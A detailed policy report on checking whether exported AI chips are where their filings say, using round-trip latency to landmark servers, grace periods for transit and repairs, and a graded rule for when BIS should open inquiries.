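In an invented case, a chip is correctly declared at a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark server is in Singapore, about 300 km away. The data centre's provider and the landmark's provider exchange traffic only in Hong Kong. A message has to travel about 2,510 km from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong and another 2,590 km to Singapore, or 5,100 km in all. If signals travel at the fibre speed and nothing else wastes time, the round trip is

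$$\frac{2 \times 5{,}100 \text{ km}}{200 \text{ km/ms}} = 51 \text{ ms}$$

instead of 3 milliseconds. The maximum distance equals the length of the path, so it also rises to 5,100 km.

| Route between chip and landmark | Round-trip time | Maximum distance from Singapore | Is any of China inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct both ways | 3 ms | 300 km | No |
| Direct one way, through Hong Kong the other | 27 ms | 2,700 km | Yes, the far south |
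| Through Hong Kong both ways | 51 ms | 5,100 km | Yes, nearly all of it |

The middle row is realistic because internet traffic often takes a different route in each direction. A detour on the way back is enough to make the result inconclusive, even if the challenge reached the chip by the shortest path.

The chip hasn't moved and its owner has done nothing wrong. But a smuggled chip in Hong Kong with a direct cable to Singapore could reply in about 26 milliseconds, and could match the 51-millisecond result by delaying its reply by another 25. BIS therefore can't avoid the false alarm by accepting every 51-millisecond reply from chips declared to be at that data centre.

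### Limits from physics

The circles so far assume that the signal travelled in a straight line at the highest speed physically possible. Delays can only make such a circle too large, so the resulting false alarms are open results rather than conflicts, unless a landmark's position or clock is wrong.

Network latency can produce many false alarms. In IAPS's informal trials with the vacuum speed, perhaps more than half of nearby assets failed the test, though the paper gives no counts. It calls these failures "false negatives" because the test is meant to confirm that an asset is close to a landmark. A regulator is looking for diverted chips, so for the regulator a flag is a positive result, and a chip at its declared site that fails the test is a false positive, or false alarm. IAPS's later outline uses "false positives" in this sense and says that repeated measurements reduce them.

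### Limits from experience

A calibrated limit is based on the delays a landmark server has measured on the networks around it, instead of on a signal's top speed. If no machine 2,000 km away has ever replied within 30 milliseconds, a chip that does is probably less than 2,000 km away.

The method that IAPS adopts comes from Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, who designed it for blockchain networks. Members of such networks can earn rewards for being in particular places, so they have a reason to lie. Each landmark server calibrates itself as follows:

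1. It pings many machines at known places and plots each one's distance against its round-trip time.
2. It draws a line along the upper edge of the points. For any delay, the line gives the greatest distance seen at that delay or a shorter one, so it never slopes down.
3. It starts with machines up to 2,000 km away, a cut-off that worked well on the researchers' data.
4. It adds any more distant machine that replied faster than the slowest machine within 2,000 km. In the paper's example the slowest took about 65 milliseconds, and this step brought in machines up to 3,500 km away. Without it, a distant machine with a good connection could pass for a nearby one.

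To check a new machine, the landmark measures 20 round-trip times and uses the line to convert the shortest into a maximum distance. The protocol excludes any landmark whose shortest time is longer than every time in its calibration data.

In the paper's data, a delay of 30 milliseconds corresponded to distances from 400 to 1,500 km. The calibrated limit at that delay is therefore about 1,500 km, while the physical limit is 3,000 km. A circle drawn with the calibrated limit as its radius has a quarter of the area of one drawn with the physical limit. Around Singapore, the larger circle would reach China and the smaller one would not, so using a calibrated limit could change an inconclusive result to agreement.

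That agreement depends on the calibration. A chip in Hong Kong with a nearly straight cable could reply to Singapore in under 30 milliseconds. If the landmark had been calibrated against a Hong Kong server with an equally good connection, the calibrated limit would rise to 2,590 km and the circle would include China again. If it had been calibrated only against servers with slower connections, the limit could wrongly clear a smuggled chip. A physical limit would make this error only if the signal travelled faster than the assumed speed.

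BFT-PoLoc also has a version for landmarks that may lie about their positions. It discards the points with the highest ratio of distance to delay before drawing the line. The discarded points can come from honest machines with very good connections, so the researchers then raise the line by a correction factor, 1.2 in their example.

### What calibration gains

Sheng and colleagues tested the protocol on 450 devices in the United States that belong to the internet measurement network RIPE Atlas. For each device, they calculated how far it could be from its claimed location, given all the landmarks' limits. They used first 22 and then 37 landmark servers in commercial clouds, and finally 450 RIPE Atlas devices as landmarks. The figures are approximate.

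| Landmarks | Honest devices placed within 100 km of their claim | Within 1,000 km | Wrongly rejected at a 1,000 km threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 37 | 25% | 85% | 15% |
| 450 | 45% | 95% | 5% |

A later test assigned false locations in the United States to 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba. Every device could have been more than 1,000 km from its claimed location, so the 1,000 km threshold rejected all the false claims. Raising the threshold to 1,500 km cut the rate of wrong rejections to 2% with 450 landmarks, but a tenth of the false claims were accepted.

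The false alarm rate depends on the type of limit used. With 450 landmarks, the calibrated line placed 95% of honest devices within 1,000 km of their claimed locations. An older method, which fits a straight line to each landmark's data, placed about 85% within that distance, and the physical limit for fibre placed 67%. Compared with the physical limit, calibration cut false alarms from about a third of honest devices to a twentieth. At that rate, 10,000 honest chips would still produce 500 false alarms.

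A threshold of 1,000 km suits a country as wide as the United States when false claims are far from the true location, but it is too loose for Hanoi, which is 135 km from the Chinese border. At a threshold of 100 km, about 55% of the devices that declared their true location would have failed, even with 450 landmarks. AI chips may fail less often, because data centres usually have faster connections than the homes and offices where many RIPE Atlas devices are.

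### Calibrated circles that miss the chip

The price of a smaller circle is that it may not contain the chip. IAPS proposes a line with about 95% of the observed points below it, so about 5% of machines are farther away than the line allows. If ten landmark servers measure an honest chip and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one circle excludes its true site is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

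A regulator who required the declared site to lie inside every circle would then find a conflict for 40% of correctly declared chips. Adding landmarks raises this share, to 64% with 20 landmarks.

BFT-PoLoc avoids this by allowing some of the circles to be wrong. It starts at the claimed location and works out, in each direction, how far away the chip could be according to each landmark. It then ignores a fixed share of these distances, starting with the smallest. With ten circles, for example, the resulting region might be the area covered by at least nine. The rule is meant to protect against dishonest landmarks, but it works equally well for an honest landmark that is poorly calibrated.

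| Circles out of ten that may miss the site | Correctly declared chips wrongly excluded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 1.2% |

These percentages again assume independent errors, so they overstate how much dropping circles helps. Chips with unusually good connections break a calibrated limit because they reply sooner than the landmark's calibration predicts for that distance. A new data centre beside a major cable might reply too soon for several landmarks' limits at once. In the extreme case, where all ten limits fail for the same chips, the rate of wrong exclusions is 5% and dropping one or two circles doesn't reduce it.

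Dropping circles also makes the region larger, so some conflicts become open results. When Sheng and colleagues allowed for 2% of their 450 landmarks being dishonest, the error rate rose from 5% to 12%. If only one landmark has a fast enough connection to Hanoi to rule out China, a rule that ignores the smallest circle discards the only useful one, so Hanoi would need at least two such landmarks.

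A landmark with the wrong position can cause the same kind of conflict, even when the distance limit is a physical one. In a test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 169 RIPE Atlas devices timed a rented machine with a B200. One reported a time of less than a millisecond, which is impossible from its distant registered location. Its circle would have excluded the machine's true site. The researchers looked for the region where the most circles overlapped and discarded that device.

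Regulators can also look for such landmarks in advance. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (2024) uses queries that every connected device already sends every four minutes to the root servers of the internet's naming system. If an answer arrives sooner than light could travel from the device's declared location to the server and back, the device can't be where its operator says. The researchers first have to remove answers from other machines that respond in a root server's place, since these can make the server seem closer than it is.

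O'Gara and colleagues describe another approach, which uses each landmark's past data to estimate how likely a chip is to be in each place, then picks the place that best fits all the landmarks. This method handles occasional odd measurements well, but its result, like VerLoc's estimates, is a best guess that a smuggler can shift.

### Repeating the measurement

The usual defence against congestion is to send about 20 pings and keep the shortest time. If one ping in ten encounters no queue on the route, and delays are independent, the chance that all 20 are delayed is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. But pings sent within a few seconds of each other tend to meet the same queue, so the chance is higher on a busy evening.

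This is why IAPS also wants measurements taken over hours or days, and a chip flagged only if the suspicious readings form a consistent pattern. The table applies this to two chips in Kuala Lumpur, each with a landmark in Singapore. One has a direct but congested route, and the other's traffic goes through Hong Kong. The times are invented, and each is the shortest of 20.

| | Monday evening | Tuesday morning | Wednesday evening | Thursday night | Shortest | Maximum distance |
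|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 31 ms | 3.4 ms | 22 ms | 3.2 ms | 3.2 ms | 320 km |
| Route through Hong Kong | 66 ms | 51.5 ms | 60 ms | 51.2 ms | 51.2 ms | 5,120 km |

Repeating the exchange removes false alarms caused by congestion but not those caused by permanent detours. The first chip's circles reached China on Monday and Wednesday, so those measurements left open whether the chip was there, but a measurement by Tuesday morning had already ruled that out. The second chip would not get below 51 milliseconds even if it repeated the exchange for a year, and its results would form the consistent pattern that IAPS would flag.

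Keeping the shortest time over a long period can hide a chip's relocation. Suppose a chip near Singapore replies quickly on Tuesday and somebody flies it to Shenzhen on Wednesday. If BIS looks only at the week's shortest time, the chip still appears to be near Singapore. BIS should therefore store the date with each result and let old results expire.

### Better landmarks and route checks

Adding a landmark closer to the chip fixes a detour only if the landmark is on a suitable network. Suppose BIS adds one in Kuala Lumpur, a few kilometres from the data centre, with a provider that meets the data centre's provider only in Hong Kong. A message then travels about 5,020 km, to Hong Kong and back, to reach a building across town, and the round trip between landmark and chip takes 50 milliseconds. A landmark on the data centre's own provider could get a reply in under a millisecond if that provider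 keeps local traffic local. Sheng and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from adding landmarks to the greater variety of internet providers. Even with 450 landmarks, some devices did badly, and the researchers suggest that these had poor connections to neighbouring providers.

Recent tests on machines with AI chips suggest that good landmarks can make location estimates much more precise. The 3,168 km circle in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* came from ordinary pings, which networks often treat as low priority and may send by indirect paths. The machine with the B200 didn't answer ordinary pings, so the researchers had RIPE Atlas devices around the world contact one of its open ports. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a circle of 79 km. The devices' combined measurements placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed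 data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

The same method placed a machine with an older Nvidia V100 within 270 km of its declared site. Its closest useful landmark gave a circle of 298 km, and the researchers attributed the difference to landmark density. A result like the B200's would be precise enough for Hanoi, but one like the V100's would not. Both tests timed the host machine instead of a signed reply from the chip, so a real location check would have to add the signing time.

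Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of roughly $25,000 a year for each landmark in a network of 100 to 500. IAPS's own very tentative figures for the machines alone are $1,500–3,000 to set one up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run it. Finding the right provider in each city may well take more effort than paying for the server.

If traffic from every landmark takes a detour, checking the route can explain it. A *traceroute* lists the routers that answer along a path and the time to each. For the Kuala Lumpur chip, it might show traffic leaving Singapore, reaching Hong Kong after 26 milliseconds and a Malaysian router after 51. IAPS would compare such routes with the measured distance, look up the routers' addresses in databases of network connections, and ask the internet providers involved.

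Explaining the latency does not confirm the chip's location. A chip in Hong Kong would also have a Hong Kong router on its path, and an owner who controls the last part of the route could imitate the Malaysian router. O'Gara and colleagues therefore regard network data as a useful addition that isn't sufficient by itself. A traceroute is more useful for finding where the two providers meet, so that BIS can rent a landmark on the right side of the detour or the data centre can ask its provider for a more direct route.

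### When the usual delay changes

A permanent detour at least gives the chip a stable delay. The chip in Kuala Lumpur will reply in about 51 milliseconds month after month. A regulator may be tempted to accept that delay as normal and watch only for the sudden changes that IAPS treats as a reason to investigate further.

The regulator can conclude more from a fall in round-trip time than from a rise. If the data centre switches to a provider with a direct line to Singapore, the round trip drops from 51 to 3 milliseconds. The new circle excludes China, so the chip cannot be there, whatever caused the drop. If the data centre switches away from such a provider, the time rises from 3 to 51 milliseconds, and the regulator cannot tell whether the chip is in Kuala Lumpur behind a new provider or in Shenzhen.

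The delays of neighbouring chips can also help to tell a moved chip from a false alarm. A new network provider affects the whole building, so all 1,000 chips in it should slow down within minutes. If only eight do, somebody has probably moved a server, or the server has a fault. A gap in the replies is another clue, because a chip can't reply while it is in a crate on an aircraft. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so if a chip signs a challenge at 10:00 with a delay of 3 milliseconds and another at 11:00 with a delay of 51, it hasn't gone to Shenzhen in between. The cause of the longer delay must be in the network or the host.

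The second observation is possible only if the landmark contacts the chip often. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS periodically ask exporters or users to start the exchange. With one request a quarter, BIS might see a 3-millisecond reply in January and a 51-millisecond reply in April, which would leave ample time to fly the chip elsewhere. Hourly checks would add little burden once the firewall was open, although owners might object to such close monitoring.

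A stable delay can also be deliberate. A smuggler who plans to move a chip to Shenzhen in June could start holding back its replies in March, so that the delay measured from Singapore is 51 milliseconds both before and after the move. BIS would see only a gap of a day or two, which could pass for maintenance, and no sudden change in the delay. But the replies since March would not have shown that the chip was outside China, so a regulator that accepts such a delay as normal for a chip should still record that it does not rule out China.

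## Chips in transit, storage and repair

A regulator can measure even a slow reply, but a new chip normally sends no reply until someone has installed it and put it online, which can be months after the filing named its site. Until then, there is no attested location to match the declared site, even if everyone involved is honest.

A chip can have several declarations in a row, say for a factory, a warehouse and a data centre. BIS should use the dates in the filings to compare each reply only with the declaration in force when the chip sent it.

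### From sale to removal

The table follows the Johor server, which leaves its builder on day 0 and goes online on day 60. The other dates are invented.

| Day | Stage | What the filing shows | What the chip shows | Mismatch expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 0 | Sold but not yet exported | The Johor building, as a future site | Nothing, or replies from the factory during tests | Yes |
| 0 to 4 | Export and customs | The Johor building, with shipping papers | Nothing | Yes |
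| 4 to 50 | Distributor's and reseller's warehouses | The Johor building, unless somebody files the warehouse | Nothing | Yes |
| 50 to 60 | In the building, waiting for power | The Johor building | Nothing | Yes |
| 60 | Installation and first attestation | The Johor building | A first reply | No |
| 60 to 900 | In service | The Johor building | Regular replies | Only from slow networks |
| 900 | Resale | The Johor building, until the seller reports the sale | Silence, then replies from the buyer's site | Yes, if the seller reported it |
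| 1,500 | Removal for scrap | The Johor building, until the owner reports the removal | Permanent silence | Yes, if the owner reported it |

Between day 0 and day 60, a server bound for Johor and one bound for Shenzhen produce the same two records. At least some smuggling happens during this period. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, and some of those chips may never have run in the country they passed through.

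Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking the licence against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving reports. These records track boxes and quantities, so they can show that a crate reached Johor but not that it held the right chips.

Resale and removal are different because a chip that has been replying stops. The IAPS protocol would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that there is a record when a chip is offline for a legitimate reason. A report of scrapping needs more proof than a report of a sale. A scrapped chip is not expected to reply again, so a false report would account for its missing replies permanently.

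### How long a new chip stays silent

The most useful figures come from a survey by the research firm Futurum Group (2026), which asked 824 people who make decisions about data-centre chips how long a new cluster of AI chips takes to go from purchase to first production use.

| Time from purchase to production | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| Under 2 months | 6.2% |
| 2 to 4 months (the remainder) | 32.0% |
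| 4 to 6 months | 38.5% |
| 6 to 9 months | 16.4% |
| 9 to 12 months | 4.4% |
| 12 months or more | 2.5% |

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes roughly half a year. One of its examples is a Meta expansion of 10,000 chips that took six months.

Much of that time is spent waiting for the hardware, and the work can go much faster once it arrives. *Three Weeks in Batam*, by the engineer rikkisnah, describes a team that validated, tested and deployed Nvidia GB200 systems for Oracle's cloud in three weeks. Oracle wanted to be first to market, so most deployments probably take longer.

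The survey also overstates how long a chip must go without attesting, because a chip can sign a challenge well before it does any production work. Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention* says the company stress-tests newly arrived machines and runs them for extended "burn-in" periods to expose early faults. If the owner has opened the firewall by then, the chip could first attest on the first day of burn-in.

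### Replies from the factory

Some chips run long before they reach their declared site, because server builders test their machines. Dell said that the first rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips for CoreWeave, a cloud company, would be assembled, tested and deployed in the United States. All three steps were in one country in that case, but a server bound for Johor, Malaysia, could easily come from a factory in Taiwan.

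Suppose the factory's test network reaches the internet and a B200 replies to a landmark server in Taipei in 1 millisecond. The chip is within 100 km of Taipei, and its declared site in Johor is more than 3,000 km away, so the declared and attested locations conflict. If BIS used only the landmark servers around Singapore, the reply would take at least 32 milliseconds and the result would be inconclusive. Both results would be false alarms, since the server containing the chip is where it should be before export.

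The builder can prevent them by filing the factory as a temporary site for the dates of the test. A reply from the factory would also let BIS confirm that the chip's key works and belongs to the serial number on the export papers. But BIS shouldn't accept that reply as the first attestation from Johor. Otherwise a server could pass the check in Taiwan and then go to Shenzhen.

Assembly in a nearby country is harder to deal with. If a distributor in Singapore builds and tests the rack, the chip's reply to the Singapore landmark server could take 2 milliseconds or less, which would be consistent with a filing for Johor. BIS would then record the chip as installed in Johor while it was still in Singapore. A smuggler could exploit this by switching the chip on once near the declared site and then shipping it to China. It would therefore be safer to require replies over, say, 30 days before treating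 an installation as confirmed.

### Short and long grace periods

The Futurum survey allows a rough estimate of how many false alarms would remain with a grace period. Assume that the grace period starts at purchase, that each survey answer represents one order, and that chips first reply when production begins. Out of 1,000 honest orders, some will not have produced a reply when the grace period ends, and each of those is a false alarm. Assume also 10 diverted orders, none of which ever produces an acceptable reply.

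| Grace period | False alarms | Diverted orders flagged | Diverted share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 938 | 10 | 1% |
| 4 months | 618 | 10 | 2% |
| 6 months | 233 | 10 | 4% |
| 9 months | 69 | 10 | 13% |
| 12 months | 25 | 10 | 29% |

Extending the grace period from two months to six prevents 705 false alarms, or about 176 for each extra month. Extending it from six months to twelve prevents another 208, or about 35 a month. The 90 days suggested for the Johor chip would work poorly under these assumptions, producing between 618 and 938 false alarms.

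A longer grace period also gives diverters more time. If a shell company buys 500 chips a month and sends them all to Shenzhen, about 1,000 chips will be gone by the time BIS gets its first flag with a two-month grace period, and about 3,000 with a six-month one. A flag won't bring those chips back, but it can stop the next shipment, and an earlier flag is more likely to come while the shell company still exists.

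No deadline measured from purchase seems to work well, because one short enough to catch a smuggler early also flags most honest buyers. Measuring from the server's delivery to the building would help much more than changing the deadline's length. If installation can be done in three weeks and most operators need no more than twice that, a deadline of 45 days after delivery would produce few false alarms. However, one engineer's account is weak evidence for those assumptions. BIS could collect better evidence in the first year of a scheme by comparing delivery dates with the dates of first replies before it enforced any deadline.

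### Other ways to cover the gap

A grace period is the simplest option because nobody has to file anything extra. The alternatives all ask somebody to report an event.

| Method | What BIS expects | Who has to act | How a diverter could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period | A reply within a fixed time of the filing | Nobody until the deadline | Wait for the deadline |
| "In transit" status | Silence until an expected arrival date | Exporter | Keep postponing the arrival |
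| First attestation due on installation | A reply within days of power-on | Operator of the site | Never report the installation |
| Advance notice of moves | Silence between two stated dates | Current owner | Sell without giving notice |

These methods work better together. In the Johor case, the exporter would file the server as in transit, with arrival due on day 50. The operator would confirm receipt by serial number, and the first attestation would be due 30 days later, on day 80. An honest operator that brings the server online on day 60 can meet this deadline 20 days early. If the server goes to Shenzhen and nobody confirms receipt, BIS knows on day 50 instead of day 90 that something is late. A dishonest operator could confirm receipt of a server it never got, but it would have signed a false statement and would still owe an attestation 30 days later.

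Arrival dates slip, so the exporter has to be able to change them. To make abuse harder, BIS could ask for evidence from someone other than the buyer, such as the carrier's tracking record, each time the exporter changes the date.

Advance notice is most useful for chips already in service, because BIS can ask for one last attestation before the owner switches the chip off. Suppose the Johor operator announces a move to its Kuala Lumpur hall. The server replies to the landmark server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds on Monday evening, and to the one in Kuala Lumpur in 1 millisecond on Wednesday morning. BIS then has fast replies from both ends of the trip and a declared reason for the gap between them. If the operator reported the move only afterwards, the gap would look suspicious until BIS received the report.

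### The H200 stock in Hong Kong

Storage can last far longer than in any of these examples. About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were stored in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026). The United States had agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy them, but Beijing was withholding permission for large-scale imports.

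The expected dates for delivering Nvidia's H200 chips to China slipped for most of the year. The Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid February* described a plan to deliver the first chips before the Lunar New Year. In May, about ten Chinese companies had US authorisation but none had received a chip, according to Quartz (2026). The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

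The news reports don't say which sites the export papers name. Suppose the papers were filed in mid-May and named data centres on the mainland. A 90-day grace period would have ended in mid-August and a 180-day one in mid-November, with most of the chips still in Hong Kong. BIS could then have received hundreds of thousands of false alarms about chips whose location everybody in the trade knew.

An "in transit" status would also fit badly, because nobody could honestly give an arrival date while the decision was up to Beijing. These chips need a *storage* status instead, which records the warehouse's address, the company responsible for the stock, and a date by which that company must confirm that the chips are still there.

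The final site may also change while the chips wait. The Standard reported that Chinese regulators had told companies they could ship the H200s to Hong Kong and use them there, although Tom's Hardware described Hong Kong as unable to power them. A company that did so would have to replace a mainland address in its filing with one in Hong Kong. A delay measurement probably couldn't show which address was correct. Central Hong Kong is about 30 km from the mainland border, so 0.3 milliseconds of extra delay would put both sides of the border in the feasible region.

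A storage status explains why a chip sends no attestations, but it doesn't show that the chip is still in its box. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had been shipped through intermediaries and indirect routes. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If 1% of the Hong Kong stock went to unapproved buyers, they would have 6,000 chips, enough for 750 servers worth 4.5 billion yuan at that price. The remaining 594,000 chips would still send no attestations, so BIS would learn of the loss only if somebody counted the stock.

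### Repairs and replacements

A chip in service can also go silent because it breaks. Avellar and Grunewald cite a physical replacement rate of about 0.45% a year among 1,056 GPUs. The figure goes back to Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, who studied Delta, a computer system at the University of Illinois. Technicians replaced 4 of its 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of its 608 H100s in 146 days. Converting the days into years of service gives

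$$\frac{4 + 2}{448 \times \frac{895}{365} + 608 \times \frac{146}{365}} = \frac{6}{1{,}342} \approx 0.45\% \text{ a year}.$$

At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year. However, the rate is based on only six failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% range is about 0.16% to 0.97%, or 160 to 970 replacements a year. The H100s alone had a rate of 0.82%, but that is based on only two failed chips.

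Each replacement creates two mismatches. The failed chip stops replying, and a spare with a different serial number starts replying from a building where it has not been declared. So 450 swaps a year could produce 900 false alarms, unless the operator reports both serial numbers in one notice. The failed chip may then go to a repair depot in another country and reply from there during tests. If the vendor repairs it and sends it to a different customer, the chip needs a new declaration.

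Probably far more chips go silent for repairs than are replaced. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to eight-chip servers, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have 250 to 625 server failures a month, which could silence 2,000 to 5,000 chips for at least a short time. Many of these repairs would presumably leave the same eight chips in the server, so the IBM rates don't contradict the 0.45% figure.

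Operators often can't say when a machine will be back from repair. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a system that trained models on up to 2,144 accelerators, where repair times depended mainly on the outside vendor's servicing schedule. A repair notice should therefore have a review date, when the operator reports progress, instead of a fixed return date.

Filing a notice for a short fault would be more trouble than it is worth. Delta's machines were available 99.3–99.4% of the time, so in a fleet of 100,000 chips with the same availability, 600 to 700 would be out of service at any moment. Some of those could still reply, because technicians let running jobs finish before a restart. The recoveries that Cui and colleagues describe in detail took between two minutes and 23 hours. BIS could ignore any gap in replies shorter than 48 hours and judge the chip by its next reply.

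An operator could use false repair reports to hide diversion, but only on a small scale. With 1,000 chips, it would expect four or five replacements a year at the combined rate and about eight at the H100 rate. It could therefore sell three or four chips a year and report them as broken without standing out, but selling 100 that way would be conspicuous. A receipt from the vendor for each failed chip would make even the small fraud difficult.

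Avellar and Grunewald use the replacement rate to argue that owners could cope with random requests to return chips. Those requests would also cause some declared absences, since a chip on its way to a US embassy can't reply either. BIS would know about these absences in advance, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it could lend the owner a spare chip in the meantime. The spare would need its own temporary declaration.

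### Trackers in selected shipments

US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, which gives them location data even while a chip is switched off. According to an August 2025 Reuters report carried by the Thai news site The Nation, the trackers are usually in the packaging of servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. BIS is typically involved in the tracking, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may be too.

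US investigators have used trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) describes their use in chip shipments as relatively new. Reuters couldn't establish how often investigators had used them for chips. Dell said it was not aware of any such government programme, and Nvidia said it doesn't put secret trackers in its products.

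For the Johor server, a tracker would cover most of the 60 days when the chip can't reply. If the tracker showed the crate in Shenzhen on day 20, BIS would have evidence of diversion 70 days before a 90-day grace period ended. This evidence would be much stronger than an open result from a delay measurement.

Someone can separate a tracker from the chip it is meant to follow. One person told Reuters they had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. A smuggler could also leave the tracker in the Johor warehouse, where it would keep reporting that location after the server had gone. Investigators would do best to treat the shipment as unconfirmed until the chip replies, and then compare its first attestation with the tracker's last position.

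## Which mismatches should trigger an inquiry

Slow networks, late installations and repairs all produce mismatches for chips that have not been diverted. If BIS opened an inquiry into every mismatch, it could spend most of its time on these chips. The share of time wasted would depend largely on how rare diversion is.

### Base rates

Suppose that 100,000 chips are in service abroad and that smugglers have diverted 1% of them, or 1,000. A check flags 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,000. All of these figures are assumptions. They give

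$$1{,}000 \times 0.9 = 900 \text{ true alarms} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 99{,}000 \times 0.02 = 1{,}980 \text{ false ones.}$$

At these error rates, more than two thirds of the check's flags would be wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 99 false alarms.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
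| 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |

The 2% may be optimistic, since Sheng and colleagues reached it only with 450 landmarks and a threshold far too loose for Southeast Asia.

The rates also apply to a single round of checks. If BIS checked every month and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 22% of honest chips, or more than 21,000, at least once over a year. If it waited for two flags in a row, each pair of checks would wrongly flag only 0.04%, or about 40 chips. But a chip behind a permanent detour will fail the second check too, so BIS can't get down to 0.1% just by repeating measurements.

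### Counting halls instead of chips

Errors on different chips aren't independent either. A thousand chips in one hall share a firewall, a network provider and a route to the landmark server. If the provider moves their traffic to a longer cable, all 1,000 may give open results within minutes, so the 1,980 false alarms could easily come from two halls.

Software that treats the chips as independent would calculate the chance of 1,000 honest chips all failing at once as $0.02^{1000}$, which is effectively zero, and report that somebody had diverted all the chips in the hall. But if one network change affects every chip in the building, the chance is 2%, the same as for a single chip. Suppose there was a 1% chance beforehand that all the hall's chips had gone to China. The 1,000 flags raise that to 31%, the same as one flag would.

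BIS should therefore open one case for all the flags that share a site and began at about the same time. It should still keep the results for each chip, because an owner could remove a server on the day the provider changes the route, hoping that BIS will close all 1,000 flags together. BIS would catch this by checking that every chip in the hall replies again once the network problem is over.

Diverted chips also come in batches, so it helps to group the same flags by seller. If ten small sites in four countries each have an open result and share no network, but all bought from the same reseller, they deserve more attention than a hall with 1,000 flags and a new internet provider.

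### A graded rule

No regulator has published a rule for responding to mismatches. The rule below is based on IAPS's advice to flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of mismatches and to make secondary checks before a formal investigation. The deadlines and the order of the signals are this report's own.

| What the measurements show | Response |
|---|---|
| One open result | Repeat the measurement automatically and contact nobody |
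| Open results for a week | Check the network route and ask the operator about it |
| A site that used to be confirmed and no longer is | Send the owner a written question with a ten-day deadline |
| A region that excludes the declared country | Open an inquiry, urgent if the region includes a restricted destination |
| A region wholly inside a restricted destination | Start a formal investigation and hold further shipments to the buyer |

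"Confirmed" here means that the two records agreed.

*One open result* is very weak evidence, and sending another 20 pings takes almost no effort. A letter to the owner would take up both sides' time, and an owner who received one after every evening of heavy network traffic would soon stop reading them. BIS should still keep the result, because it may be the start of a pattern.

If results stay open for a week, ordinary congestion is an unlikely cause. A week includes quiet nights and a weekend, and it outlasts most attacks that flood landmark servers with traffic, which IAPS expects to last only hours. The remaining explanations include a permanent detour in the traffic's route, a badly placed landmark server and a diverted chip. Asking the operator's network engineer is a proportionate response, because the engineer may know at once that the building's traffic leaves through Hong Kong.

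The significance of a week of open results depends on the results from nearby halls. If several halls in Kuala Lumpur regularly produce a clear result and one never does, that hall is unusual. In Hanoi, without a landmark server in the north, every hall would give open results indefinitely, so BIS would learn nothing new from another week of them. It would do better to confirm a Hanoi hall once by other means and then watch for changes.

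*Lost confirmation* is a stronger signal because the site has produced clear results before. If a hall passed every check until March and fails every check in April, a permanent detour can't be the reason. Something has changed, and the owner should know what it is. The same applies to a chip that stops replying for more than 48 hours without a repair or transfer notice. BIS should count from the last reply that ruled out China, since the chip could have left at any time after that.

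A *conflict with the declared country* means that something in the records is wrong, provided that BIS used the physical limit. Calibrated limits can exclude the country a chip is actually in, so BIS should recalculate the region with the physical limit before contacting anyone. If the conflict remains, an inquiry is justified whatever the cause, because even an innocent mistake leaves BIS with a false record. The urgency varies. For the Tokyo chip that turned up in Sydney, BIS could allow 30 days for a corrected filing. But if a chip filed for Johor replies to a landmark server in Taipei in 15 milliseconds, BIS should look at the case the same day, because the chip is within 1,500 km of Taipei. That area excludes all of Malaysia and includes Shanghai and Shenzhen.

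Two landmark servers outside China can be enough to establish a *region wholly inside a restricted destination*. Suppose a chip in Guangzhou replies to Hanoi in 10 milliseconds and to Taipei in 11. At the fibre speed, it is within 1,000 km of Hanoi and 1,100 km of Taipei. The nearest point in Vietnam is about 1,430 km from Taipei, and the nearest island under Taiwan's control is about 1,130 km from Hanoi. The only land inside both circles is in China, counting Hong Kong and Macau.

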